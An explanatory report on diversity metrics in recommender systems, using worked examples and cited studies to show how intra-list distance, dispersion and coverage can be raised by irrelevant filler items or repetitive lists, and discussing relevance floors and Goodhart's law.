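# How diversity metrics in recommender systems can be met while feed quality falls

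## What recommender systems optimise and how variety is measured

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person when the catalogue is too large for anyone to look through. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories or posts. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the field to two systems from the early 1990s. Tapestry was an email filter that Xerox PARC developed in 1992. GroupLens, in 1994, recommended news items to a reader by finding other readers with similar ratings.

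Designers of recommender systems have long aimed for relevance, meaning how well an item suits a particular user, as predicted by the system or shown by the user's later behaviour or rating. Many now also want variety, which they measure with a formula, usually the average distance between the items in a list. A list that nobody would enjoy can still score well, so it helps to know exactly what each formula measures.

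### How a feed is made

Large services build a feed in stages because they cannot run their best model on the whole catalogue each time someone opens the app. At Tencent, according to *TGR* (2026), the catalogues hold tens to hundreds of millions of items, and each stage has tens of milliseconds to run.

The first stage, candidate generation, cuts the catalogue down to a pool. In the version that *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the system stores each user and item as an embedding (a list of numbers learned from data) and keeps the items whose embeddings are similar enough to the user's. This stage tends to keep too many items rather than too few. A slower, more accurate ranking model then scores each candidate for relevance. The last stage, re-ranking, chooses and orders the final list. *E2E-GRec* (2025) notes that operators bring in other aims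 at this stage, such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

The relevance score usually combines several predictions about what the user will do. X's May 2026 description of the code behind its For You feed lists fifteen actions whose probability the model predicts for each post, including liking, replying, sharing, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights for hostile actions such as muting and reporting. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* page, updated in June 2026, lists similar predictions, such as whether the user will comment, open the author's profile or turn on the sound, and adds a language model's rating of how informative the post is.

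A common way to re-rank is to build the list one item at a time. Antikacioglu, Bajpai and Ravi (2018), in *A New System-Wide Diversity Measure for Recommendations with Efficient Algorithms*, give the rule for a method called maximal marginal relevance: at each step, add the candidate *i* with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{rel}(i) + \lambda \min_{j \in S} d(i,j)$$

where *S* is the list so far, rel(*i*) is the relevance score and *d* is a distance between two items. The trade-off weight λ is the share of the objective that goes to diversity: 0 means relevance only and 1 means diversity only. (Antikacioglu and his co-authors put λ on relevance instead, so readers of the literature need to check which way round a paper has it.)

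Suppose the list already holds a football clip, and the next item will be either a second football clip with relevance 0.9 and distance 0, or a cooking clip with relevance 0.6 and distance 1. At λ = 0.2 the football clip scores higher (0.72 to 0.68), but at λ = 0.3 the cooking clip does (0.72 to 0.63).

Another design multiplies instead of adding. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system for notifications, but its method can also be applied to feeds. The system compares each candidate with recently sent notifications along several dimensions, such as author and product type, and multiplies the relevance score by one minus a weight for each match. If the weights are 0.5 for a repeated author and 0.25 for a repeated product type, a candidate that matches on both has its score reduced from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3.

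*TGR* reports a move at Tencent away from the staged design and towards models that generate the whole list at once. These models are trained for diversity as well as ranking accuracy and user interest. They may need no separate re-ranking step, but their designers still have to decide what counts as a diverse list.

### How to score relevance, and why relevance alone repeats itself

The usual score for the relevance of a ranked list is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each item contributes its relevance, divided by a discount that grows with its position *k*:

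$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

nDCG is DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If a user wants two out of three items and the system puts them first and third, DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 0.92.

Each term in that sum concerns a single item, so ten near-copies of a clip the user likes can reach an nDCG of 1. A system that optimises only for relevance tends to produce such lists, partly because of how relevance is calculated. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the relevance score is the dot product of the user's embedding and the item's embedding. Two clips with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score, so if one reaches the top of the list, the other ranks just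 below it. Ranking models are often designed in a way that prevents them from correcting for this. At X, the model scores each post without access to the other candidates, which keeps the scores consistent and reusable, and a separate step then lowers the scores of repeated authors.

Past behaviour adds to the effect. In Meta's example, someone likes both reels and stories but has recently opened more stories, so a model that relies on recent engagement sends them only stories.

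### Reasons for wanting variety

People who ask for variety want it for several different reasons, and it matters which one they have in mind.

One reason for variety is uncertainty about what the user wants now. Suppose a user wants football on six evenings out of ten and cooking on the other four. Every football clip then has a predicted relevance of about 0.6 and every cooking clip about 0.4, so sorting by score fills all ten places with football, and the whole list is useless on four evenings out of ten. A list of five football clips and five cooking clips has lower average relevance (0.5 against 0.6) but always includes something the user wants. Castells and Jannach make the same point about comedies and documentaries, and call the one-genre list a "double-or-nothing bet".

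A taste for variety differs from uncertainty about what a user wants, because it remains when the uncertainty is gone. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from web search, in which a query for "jaguar" may be about the car or the animal, so a search engine should show both. But a person who certainly means the animal still does not want ten pictures of the same jaguar from the same angle.

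Variety can also help discovery, because a list that differs from what the user has chosen before may reveal a new interest, and the system learns from the attempt. It matters to suppliers too. If a few popular items take most of the places, small sellers and new creators get little exposure and may leave, which Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both count as a harm to the market as well as to the sellers. For news and politics, many people believe that citizens should encounter a range of viewpoints and sources whether or not they asked for them. The range that users are actually shown is called exposure diversity, and it is valued for its benefit to the public rather than to the individual user.

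No single list serves all of these. Someone who wants only cooking videos tonight gains little from a list that helps small football channels.

### Measures of variety within one list

A list of four clips might have two about football, one about cooking and one about jazz. We can define the distance between two clips as 0 if they share a subject and 1 if they do not.

Intra-list distance (ILD) is the average distance over all pairs of items in the list. For *n* items,

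$$\mathrm{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

The four clips form six pairs, five of them at distance 1, so ILD is 5/6, or about 0.83. (Castells and Jannach's printed formula counts every pair twice without adjusting the fraction in front, so it gives double the average.) Intra-list similarity (ILS) is the same calculation with similarity in place of distance, so lower values mean more variety. Here it is 1/6. With plain labels like these, ILS is also the probability that two clips drawn at random from the list share a subject. Ecologists call this Simpson's index and use it to describe the mix of species in a habitat.

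Dispersion is the smallest distance between any two items:

$$\mathrm{Dispersion} = \min_{i \neq j} d(i,j)$$

The two football clips bring it to 0 for this list, whatever the other pairs look like.

Category coverage counts the categories in a list. The list here covers three subjects, or 3/12 = 0.25 as a share if the catalogue has twelve. Wu and colleagues argue that this measure is closer to how people judge a list, since people don't average distances between vectors when they look at a screen. This is plausible, but they present it as an argument, not an experimental finding.

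A count of categories ignores proportions. Nine football clips and one cooking clip cover two subjects, and so do five of each. Entropy tells these lists apart. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the list in category *c*,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The nine-to-one list has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the five-to-five list has 1 bit. The four clips, with subject shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, have an entropy of 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2 if each clip had a different subject.

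Reordering the items doesn't change the value of any of these formulas, even though a user who stops scrolling after five posts sees only the first five. Wu and colleagues list a variant of ILD for sequences that averages only over pairs of items within a few positions of each other, which suits a feed better.

### Variety across all users

Aggregate diversity is variety across all users' lists together. The simplest measure is catalogue coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list:

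$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of distinct items in all lists}}{\text{number of items in the catalogue}}$$

If a shop with 1,000 books ever recommends only 50 of them, its coverage is 0.05. One appearance counts as much as a million, so coverage says nothing about how evenly the exposure falls. For that, researchers borrow the Gini coefficient from the study of incomes. With *N* items, *e<sub>i</sub>* the number of times item *i* appears in anyone's list, and *ē* the average of those numbers,

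$$G = \frac{1}{2N^2\bar{e}} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |e_i - e_j|$$

It is 0 when every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets all of it.

A recommender system can score high on variety within lists and low on aggregate diversity, or the reverse. Suppose A and B are football clips, C and D are jazz clips, and each of two users receives two items. If the system gives both users A and C, each list covers both topics, but only two of the four items are recommended. If it gives the first user A and B and the second user C and D, all four items are recommended, but each list covers only one topic.

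| | Both users get A and C | One gets A and B, the other C and D |
|---|---|---|
| ILD of each list | 1 | 0 |
| Catalogue coverage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.5 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, each user sees a mixed list, but half the catalogue is never shown. In the right-hand column, every item is shown to someone, but each user sees only one subject. Real systems can resemble either. Wu and colleagues mention a shop that shows every customer the same five dissimilar best-sellers, which resembles the left-hand column. A platform that announces more "diversity" may therefore mean a change its users would never notice.

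A measure's name does not always show which kind of diversity it measures. Mean inter-list diversity is a measure of aggregate diversity, although it seems to measure how personal the lists are. It compares the lists of every pair of users and rises as they have fewer items in common. *Demonstrating the Equivalence of List Based and Aggregate Metrics* (Ferrari Dacrema, 2021) proved that, for lists of equal length, its value depends only on how often each item appears in total, not on which users receive it.

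### Every distance rests on a choice of features

ILD, ILS and dispersion all need a measure of distance between items, and someone has to choose what data it compares. The data are broadly of three kinds: labels such as genre, the item's own text or images, and patterns of use, where two songs count as close if the same people play them.

Antikacioglu and colleagues use genre labels to measure how different two films are. Each film has a vector with a 1 for every genre it belongs to, and the distance between two films is based on the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With the usual formula, one minus the cosine, an action film is at distance 0.29 from an action comedy and at distance 1 from a romance. The same formula works on embeddings, but there the numbers don't correspond to named features, so nobody can say directly what makes two items close.

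The distance between two items can also depend on the user. Wu and colleagues describe a distance based on which items in a user's history led the system to make each recommendation. Suppose the system recommends one film because the user liked P and Q, and another because the user liked Q and R. The two films share one of three favourites, so the distance between them is 2/3. For a user with a different history, the same two films could be at distance 0 or 1.

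Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) treats mixing media types, such as placing photos between videos, as one kind of diversity and variety of subject as another. For subject, its example is a session of basketball videos by several authors. That session has maximum variety if the feature is author but none if the feature is subject. An ILD of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which features were used, and values computed from different features are not comparable.

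### Novelty and serendipity

Novelty means that an item is unfamiliar to the user, whereas diversity means that the items in a list differ from one another. Castells and Jannach give the example of a list containing Enya's "Orinoco Flow" and AC/DC's "Highway to Hell", which is diverse but not novel because almost everyone has heard both songs. Two obscure recordings that sound alike would be novel but not diverse.

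A system rarely has a record of everything a person has come across, so novelty is often estimated from rarity. One formula takes the negative logarithm of an item's share of all recorded interactions, which gives less-used items higher novelty scores. A more personal version measures the distance between the recommendations and what the user has consumed before.

By the most common definition, a serendipitous item is both unexpected and welcome. "Yesterday" isn't serendipitous for a Beatles fan because it is highly relevant but unsurprising, and a random track from an unknown band falls short because the fan will probably skip it. A simple way to measure serendipity is to compute novelty only over the items that turned out to be relevant.

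### Proxies, Goodhart's law and gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. ILD is a proxy for whatever benefit the person measuring it hopes to get from variety. The relevance score is also a proxy, since, as Castells and Jannach point out, a past purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item.

The measures of variety above are all relevance-blind, meaning they don't depend on whether the user wants the items, so random picks can score well. This is harmless when people use the measures to describe lists that a system made for other reasons, but it causes problems once raising the score becomes the aim. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about British monetary policy in 1975.

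In this report, gaming a metric means raising it without serving its purpose, whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. The optimiser, which is the re-ranking or training procedure that searches for high-scoring lists, can do this without any intent. The platform can do it by choosing which metric to report to its managers, its users or a regulator, and which features to compute it from. Suppliers can do it because they often label their own content, and a creator who mislabels a clip changes its measured distance from everything else in the list.

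## How irrelevant items raise a diversity score

Often the easiest way to raise a list's ILD is to add something the user doesn't want. Such an addition is a filler item: it has little relevance, but its presence raises the diversity score. The argument that an optimiser will choose filler is short:

1. The ILD of a list depends only on the distances between its items.
2. Items the user does not want tend to lie far from the items the user does want.
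3. The optimiser chooses lists at least partly for their ILD.
4. So if ILD has enough weight, the optimiser will choose lists that contain filler.

How much weight is enough is a matter of arithmetic, and five items are sufficient to show it.

### Crime films, jazz and a cartoon

Suppose a service has to fill four places from five candidates. A1, A2 and A3 are crime films, each with relevance 0.9 for this user and at distance 0.2 from the other two. B is a jazz documentary with relevance 0.8, at distance 0.8 from the crime films. X is a cartoon for toddlers with relevance 0.05, at distance 1 from everything else.

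The obvious list is the three crime films and the documentary. Three of its six pairs are at distance 0.2 and three are at 0.8, so its ILD is 0.50. If the cartoon replaces A3, one pair is at 0.2, two are at 0.8 and three are at 1, and the ILD rises to 0.80.

| List | Mean relevance | ILD |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, B | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| A1, A2, B, X | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, give the usual objective for a whole list, which is a weighted sum of the two columns:

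$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{mean relevance} + \lambda\times\mathrm{ILD}$$

The list without the cartoon scores higher at λ = 0.3 (0.76 to 0.70), but the list with the cartoon scores higher at λ = 0.5 (0.73 to 0.69). The two scores are equal at λ ≈ 0.41. Above that value, the list with the cartoon scores higher even though it is the worse list.

The same calculation works for any swap of one item for another. Let Δ*r* be the relevance lost and Δ*d* the gain in average distance to the rest of the list. In a list of *n* items, mean relevance falls by Δ*r*/*n*. Each item belongs to *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is a share of 2/*n*, so ILD rises by 2Δ*d*/*n*. The length of the list cancels out, and the swap pays once λ exceeds

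$$\lambda^* = \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta r + 2\,\Delta d}$$

Here Δ*r* is 0.85. A3's average distance from the other three items is 0.4 and X's is 1, so Δ*d* is 0.6 and λ* is 0.85/2.05, or 0.41 again. The 2 in the formula means that, at equal weights, a point of distance counts twice as much as a point of relevance.

### Do the premises hold?

By definition, ILD does not take relevance into account. Relevance could affect the score only through the distance measure, and that can make the problem worse. The personalised distance from the previous section, for example, compares the parts of a user's history that led to each recommendation. A cartoon that resembles nothing in the history has no such parts to share with other items, so it gets the maximum distance of 1 from all of them.

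The premise that unwanted items lie far from wanted ones is less certain. There is some reason to expect it, because recommenders usually predict relevance from an item's closeness to what the user liked before, so a low score often means that the item is unlike those things. But a user may not want a bad crime film that is close to their past favourites, and may want the jazz documentary even though it is distant from them. The argument needs only a few distant, unwanted items, because an optimiser that searches a large catalogue can use those to raise the diversity score even if most unwanted items are nearby.

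Only some uses of ILD select for high scores. A re-ranking step with a diversity term does, and so does a training procedure that includes ILD in its loss function, a design that Wu and colleagues also describe. A team that tries ten versions of a recommender and launches the one with the highest ILD is also selecting on it, but the effect is weaker because there are only ten versions to choose from, compared with millions of possible lists.

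### Greedy re-ranking, step by step

Trying every possible list is impractical, because there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways to choose ten items from a pool of 500. A greedy procedure instead adds one item at a time, always the one that scores highest given the items already chosen, and never removes an item. This takes at most 5,000 evaluations for the same pool. Ohsaka and Togashi note that a greedy search for ILD alone always reaches at least half of the best possible value, and in practice gets close to it.

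The best-known greedy rule is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), whose formula is in the previous section. Carbonell and Goldstein introduced it in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998) to reduce repetition in search results and summaries while keeping them relevant. Its diversity term is the candidate's distance to the nearest item already in the list.

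With λ = 0.6, MMR makes its first pick from the five candidates by relevance alone, because the list is empty and there are no distances to measure. The crime films tie for the highest relevance, and MMR adds A1 to the list.

| List so far | Score of A2 and A3 | Score of B | Score of X | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.62 | B |
| A1, B | 0.48 | – | 0.62 | X |
| A1, B, X | 0.48 | – | – | A2 |

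The documentary comes second, as one would hope. None of the remaining items is both relevant and different, so the cartoon ranks above the remaining crime films and takes third place, ahead of a film the user would much rather see.

Under this rule the cartoon enters the list once λ exceeds about 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the objective that scores whole lists. Ohsaka and Togashi use a third version in their experiments, which adds the candidate's full relevance to the change it makes in the list's diversity score. With ILD as the diversity score, the threshold rises to about 0.72, because this version counts the whole relevance gap of 0.85, while an objective based on mean relevance counts only a quarter of it in a list of four. Readers can therefore learn very little from a value such as λ = 0.6 without the exact formula.

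### How well random lists score

If irrelevant items raise ILD, a list of random items should do well on it. Ohsaka and Togashi included such lists as a baseline when they compared diversity measures on 3,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and 720 magazine subscriptions from Amazon. For every list length from 2 to 128, they compared the ILD of a random list with the ILD that greedy maximisation reached, and averaged the ratios.

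| Distance calculated from | MovieLens | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Genre or category labels | 0.877 | 0.966 |
| User behaviour | 0.345 | 0.142 |

Picking items at random achieves 88% to 97% of the intra-list diversity (ILD) that a deliberate search achieves when ILD is calculated from labels, but at most 35% when it is calculated from user behaviour.

The label distance between two items is one minus the fraction of their combined labels that they share. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the items have no label in common. Amazon's magazines have 165 categories, so two random magazines seldom share many labels. The films have only 18 genres, so overlaps are more common and random lists score slightly lower.

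Under the behaviour distance, few pairs of items are close to the maximum distance apart. Ohsaka and Togashi compressed the table of which users had interacted with which items into a vector of 32 numbers for each item. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a large table by its main patterns, and then measured the straight-line distance between the vectors. They don't discuss why random lists do badly here, but the method may explain it. The squared lengths of all the item vectors must add up to 32, so with 3,000 films a typical vector has a length of about 0.1, and two typical films are at most 0.2 apart. Two vectors could in principle be up to 1.41 apart, but only a few films can have vectors long enough to come near that distance. Greedy search finds these outlying films, which a random draw mostly misses.

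Choosing items at random produces a high ILD when most pairs in the catalogue are already near the maximum distance. This tends to happen when distance is measured by genre labels, which are also the easiest features to explain to a manager or a regulator. A high ILD by genre is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose the items carefully.

These figures measure only distance. Ohsaka and Togashi did not ask anyone whether the random lists were good, though most of a catalogue is irrelevant to any one user. In *What recommenders recommend*, Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) warn that adding random items easily raises diversity or serendipity but may make users think less of the system. They conclude that it often makes little sense to optimise one such measure alone, and advise looking at several together. This warning comes from their introduction, not from their experimental results.

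### What the last points of diversity cost

The behaviour distance may still be unsafe even though random lists score low under it, because an optimiser doesn't pick items at random. Ohsaka and Togashi tested this with a working recommender on 2,000 films and 2,800 users from MovieLens. They hid a fifth of the ratings for testing, predicted relevance from the rest, and built a list of 50 films for each user at thirteen values of λ. They scored relevance by nDCG, counting a film as relevant if it was among the user's hidden ratings, and expressed ILD as a share of the ILD that greedy maximisation reached.

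Relevance fell as diversity rose. The table gives two points on the relevance-diversity curve for each of two diversity objectives, dispersion and Gaussian ILD, which is a compromise between ILD and dispersion.

| Objective | nDCG | Share of greedy ILD |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, λ = 0.2 | 0.457 | 0.870 |
| Dispersion, further along the curve | about 0.25 | 0.948 |
| Gaussian ILD, λ = 0.7 | 0.445 | 0.877 |
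| Gaussian ILD, further along the curve | about 0.25 | 0.966 |

In both cases, gaining the last eight or nine points of ILD lowered nDCG by about 45%. Ohsaka and Togashi stress the part of the curve where a moderate λ raises diversity without much loss of accuracy. The two observations are consistent because the list can first add distant items that are still relevant, like the jazz documentary. Once it has used those up, more distance has to come from irrelevant items like the cartoon. The table also confirms that λ means little by itself, since 0.2 for one objective and 0.7 for the other gave nearly the same averages.

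Relevance may fall less than the nDCG figures suggest. Liu, Reiner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* that in tests on past data, users never saw the recommendations and may not have known that the less popular items existed. A film that someone would have enjoyed but never came across therefore counts as irrelevant. Diverse lists probably contain more such films, so some of the items that look like filler in these tests may be relevant.

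### Catalogue coverage and its repair

Irrelevant items can also raise measures of aggregate diversity. Liu and colleagues point out that a system that recommends at random can have very high catalogue coverage and extremely low accuracy. Suppose a shop shows each of 500 customers ten random books out of 1,000. Each book has a 1% chance of being in any one customer's list. The chance that it is in no one's list is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so coverage is over 99%.

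Coverage can also rise for good reasons. Wu and colleagues describe a fashion recommender that combined four algorithms, one for each type of purchase (gifts, for example, or clothes to go with an earlier purchase). Coverage rose from 24% to 78%, the purchasing rate rose by 3.2% and the average customer spent $13 more. Recommending clothes at random could have produced the same coverage, so only the sales figures show that these recommendations were better.

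Liu and colleagues propose a repair, which they call correct coverage:

$$\text{Correct coverage} = \frac{\text{number of distinct items recommended to and clicked by at least one user}}{\text{number of distinct items that could be recommended}}$$

Suppose customers click on one in a hundred of the random books. The chance that a given customer both sees and clicks on a given book is then 0.01 × 0.01, so over 500 customers about 5% of the books get a click, and correct coverage is about 0.05. A rival system that spreads its recommendations evenly over just 300 books, and gets clicks on one in ten of its recommendations, scores about 0.25. The rival now ranks above the random system, as it should.

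The repair works less well as the number of users grows, because one click is enough for an item to count. With 50,000 customers instead of 500, the random system gets at least one click on more than 99% of the books, while the rival's score can never exceed 0.30. A large platform would need a stricter test, such as a minimum share of recommendations that lead to a click.

### Which form of Goodhart's law this is

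Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, and choosing high values of the proxy also selects for error.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual cases, where the relationship that people observed between proxy and goal no longer holds.
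- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't carry over to the goal.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the proxy.

Filler is mainly an extremal problem. When a system builds lists for relevance alone, the user might want nearly every item, so more distance between items means more useful variety. Someone who studied only those lists could reasonably leave relevance out of the measure, because it hardly varies. But relevance varies a great deal in lists optimised for ILD. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that a simplified measure is roughly right for the cases people have seen and wrong for the cases that selection produces.

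Regressional error is present too, but it can't explain the whole effect. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be less good than their height suggests, but a taller team is still better on average. Likewise, in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, requiring a higher proxy value still raises the expected value of the goal. Adding the cartoon, however, raises the score and makes the list worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful, as it is with filler.

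*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. In the example, a team that tries λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the whole-list objective never sees the cartoon, and may wrongly conclude that 0.5 is also safe.

A causal failure can arise alongside filler if diversity correlates with satisfaction but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people with wide interests may get more varied lists and also be easier to please. ILD and satisfaction would then be correlated across users, but raising the ILD of a list for someone who only likes crime films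 would not make them more satisfied.

A platform can also change its diversity score without changing any recommendation list, by measuring the distance between items with genre labels instead of behaviour data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and treat it as a causal failure. If a supplier mislabels a clip to make it look different, that is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

### Keeping filler out

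In real systems, candidate generation removes most irrelevant items before re-ranking. MMR had a similar limit from the start. Carbonell and Goldstein applied it only to documents that passed a relevance threshold, which could be a minimum score or a maximum number of documents. This threshold let them recommend a heavy weight on diversity. For a first look at a subject, they suggest a setting equivalent to λ = 0.7 here (0.3 in their notation, where λ is the weight on relevance). In a pilot study with five students, four chose MMR over plain relevance ranking for a search task.

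A candidate pool of fixed size can still contain many irrelevant items. If the pool is always the best 500 candidates, a user with narrow tastes may have 40 worth showing and 460 that are filler. A minimum relevance score for each item, or relevance floor, avoids this and guarantees that no list's mean relevance falls below the floor. But the optimiser will then favour distant items that only just pass. Suppose the floor is 0.5, and the pool contains a gardening programme with relevance 0.5 at distance 1 from everything. By the formula for λ*, it replaces a crime film once λ exceeds 0.25, well below the value at which the cartoon would have. The damage is smaller, because mean relevance is 0.775 instead of 0.66.

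A floor on the list's average relevance is much weaker than a floor on each item's relevance. The list with the cartoon passes an average floor of 0.65 because the more relevant crime films bring its mean up to 0.66.

Combining relevance and diversity differently doesn't necessarily help either. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and others that first keeps only items the user rated highly compared with that user's average, then looks for the set with the best harmonic mean of a relevance score and ILD. The harmonic mean is supposed to give a low score to a list that is poor on either count. But in the crime example, the harmonic mean of mean relevance and ILD is 0.64 for the good list and 0.72 for the list with the cartoon. In a method of this kind, the filter keeps irrelevant items out, rather than the harmonic mean.

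Another reply is to keep λ small, but how small it must be depends on the scale of the relevance scores. Distances in the example can't exceed 1, so when λ is below 0.30, no item as irrelevant as the cartoon can replace a crime film under the whole-list objective, however distant it is from the others. Many systems use predicted click probabilities as relevance scores, and these are often small. If every relevance score in the example were a tenth of its size, with the order of preference unchanged, the λ above which the cartoon gets in would drop from 0.41 to 0.07, and even a λ of 0.1 would admit it. This threshold also varies from user to user, since it depends on how many relevant and different items each has.

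All of these protections rely on predicted relevance, which is a proxy for what the user wants. Among thousands of distant items, some will pass the floor only because the model overestimates their relevance, and the model has the least evidence about items unlike anything in the user's history. Relevance-aware metrics, which give credit for variety only or mainly among items the user wants, depend on the same predictions.

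Wrongly excluding a relevant item is harder to notice than including an irrelevant one. If the user's two-year-old has just started watching on the same account, the cartoon is a good recommendation. A strict relevance floor keeps it out of the list, so the system can't learn that its prediction was wrong.

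## How a list can score as varied while repeating itself

Filler raises a diversity score by adding items the user doesn't want. But a repetitive list can also score well even if the user wants every item in it, and a relevance floor doesn't prevent that.

Suppose a listener enjoys songs at every tempo. We can place the songs on a line from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest) and measure the distance between two songs as the difference in their positions. One playlist has two slow ballads and two fast dance tracks, and another has four songs spaced evenly along the line.

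| Positions of the four songs | ILD | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

ILD is higher for the pairs of duplicates. When the songs are sorted by tempo, the gap between two neighbours counts towards every pair that has one song on each side of it. In a list of four, the outer gaps therefore count three times each and the middle gap counts four times. Since the gaps can't add up to more than 1, ILD is highest when the middle gap is 1 and the two songs at each end have the same tempo. The difference grows with the length of the list. With ten songs, the middle gap counts 25 times and the outermost gaps nine times each.

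Removing exact copies beforehand changes little. If songs must be at least 0.05 apart, four songs at 0, 0.05, 0.95 and 1 still have an ILD of 0.65.

The same thing happens with two features. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points on each corner gives the highest possible average distance between points, 0.91. An even grid of 16 different points gives 0.71.

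### Maximising one measure and scoring the other

Ohsaka and Togashi tested whether a list with a high ILD also tends to have a high dispersion, and the reverse. They found the list of *k* items that maximises one measure, computed the second measure for that list, and divided the result by the highest value of the second measure that any list of *k* items could reach. A ratio of 1 means that maximising the first measure also maximises the second.

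Their theorem gives a guarantee in one direction. Let *D* be the largest distance between any two items in the catalogue, and *d<sub>k</sub>* the highest dispersion that any list of *k* items can have. Then

$$\frac{\text{ILD of the list with the highest dispersion}}{\text{highest possible ILD}} \ge \frac{d_k}{D}$$

The theorem holds because every pair in that list is at least *d<sub>k</sub>* apart, so the average distance is at least *d<sub>k</sub>*, and no list can have an average above *D*. A greedy search may miss the best list, so its guarantee is only the larger of *d<sub>k</sub>*/2*D* and 1/*k*. For the playlists, *d*<sub>4</sub> is 1/3 and *D* is 1, so the theorem guarantees a third of the highest ILD. The evenly spaced songs reach 0.56/0.67, or 83%.

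A catalogue made of two tight clusters shows that the guarantee can't be improved much. Suppose items in the same cluster are a tiny distance ε apart and items in different clusters are 1 apart. Any list of three or more items includes at least two from the same cluster, so its dispersion is ε. Ten items split evenly between the clusters have an ILD of about 0.56, and ten items from one cluster have an ILD of ε, but both lists have the same dispersion.

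A high ILD, however, does not guarantee any dispersion. Ohsaka and Togashi construct a catalogue with many copies of an item at each end of a line and single items in between. The list with the highest ILD consists entirely of copies and has a dispersion of 0, and a greedy search for ILD also picks duplicates. The smallest version of their construction is the playlist example stretched to three times the length.

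Such worst cases might be rare in practice, so the researchers ran the same comparison on the MovieLens films and Amazon magazines from the previous section, and on 1,000 random points in an ellipse. They used greedy search both to build the lists and to set the maximum. The table gives averages over list lengths from 2 to 128.

| Items and distance | Share of greedy dispersion reached by maximising ILD | Share of greedy ILD reached by maximising dispersion |
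|---|---|---|
| Films, user behaviour | 0.424 | 0.941 |
| Films, genres | 0.153 | 0.959 |
| Magazines, user behaviour | 0.211 | 0.975 |
| Magazines, categories | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| Points in an ellipse | 0.041 | 0.684 |

On the real data, maximising dispersion still reaches at least 94% of the attainable ILD, but maximising ILD reaches less than half of the attainable dispersion. In the ellipse, maximising ILD selected two clumps of points at opposite ends, about 1.8 apart, and none from the middle.

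The repeats came fairly late with the films. The list built for ILD from genre labels contained films with identical sets of genres by the 23rd film, and the one built from behaviour vectors contained nearly identical vectors by the 34th. The extremes take longer to run out than on a line, which has only two ends, because 18 genres allow up to 18 films that share no genre with one another.

ILD doesn't always penalize a copy. Suppose a list holds a comedy, a western and a musical, each with a single genre label. Under the label distance from the previous section, a second comedy is at distances 0, 1 and 1 from these films, in that order, and a musical western is at distances 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Both sets of distances add up to 2, so ILD is the same whichever film joins the list, although only the musical western adds anything new. Dispersion would be 0 with the second comedy and 1/2 with the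 musical western.

A feed of ten films from a catalogue like MovieLens might therefore contain no duplicates even if the optimiser used ILD alone. But a re-ranking step chooses from candidates that already suit one user, and these may differ mainly in one respect, as the songs do, so repetition could start with the third item.

### Why dispersion fails in turn

Dispersion detects the repetition in the paired playlist, but it depends only on the two most similar items. Once two items coincide, dispersion is 0, and adding other items can't raise it. A list of 50 songs with a single repeat has the same dispersion as 50 copies of one song. In Ohsaka and Togashi's tests with genre labels, which are identical for many films, dispersion fell to almost 0 at moderate list lengths.

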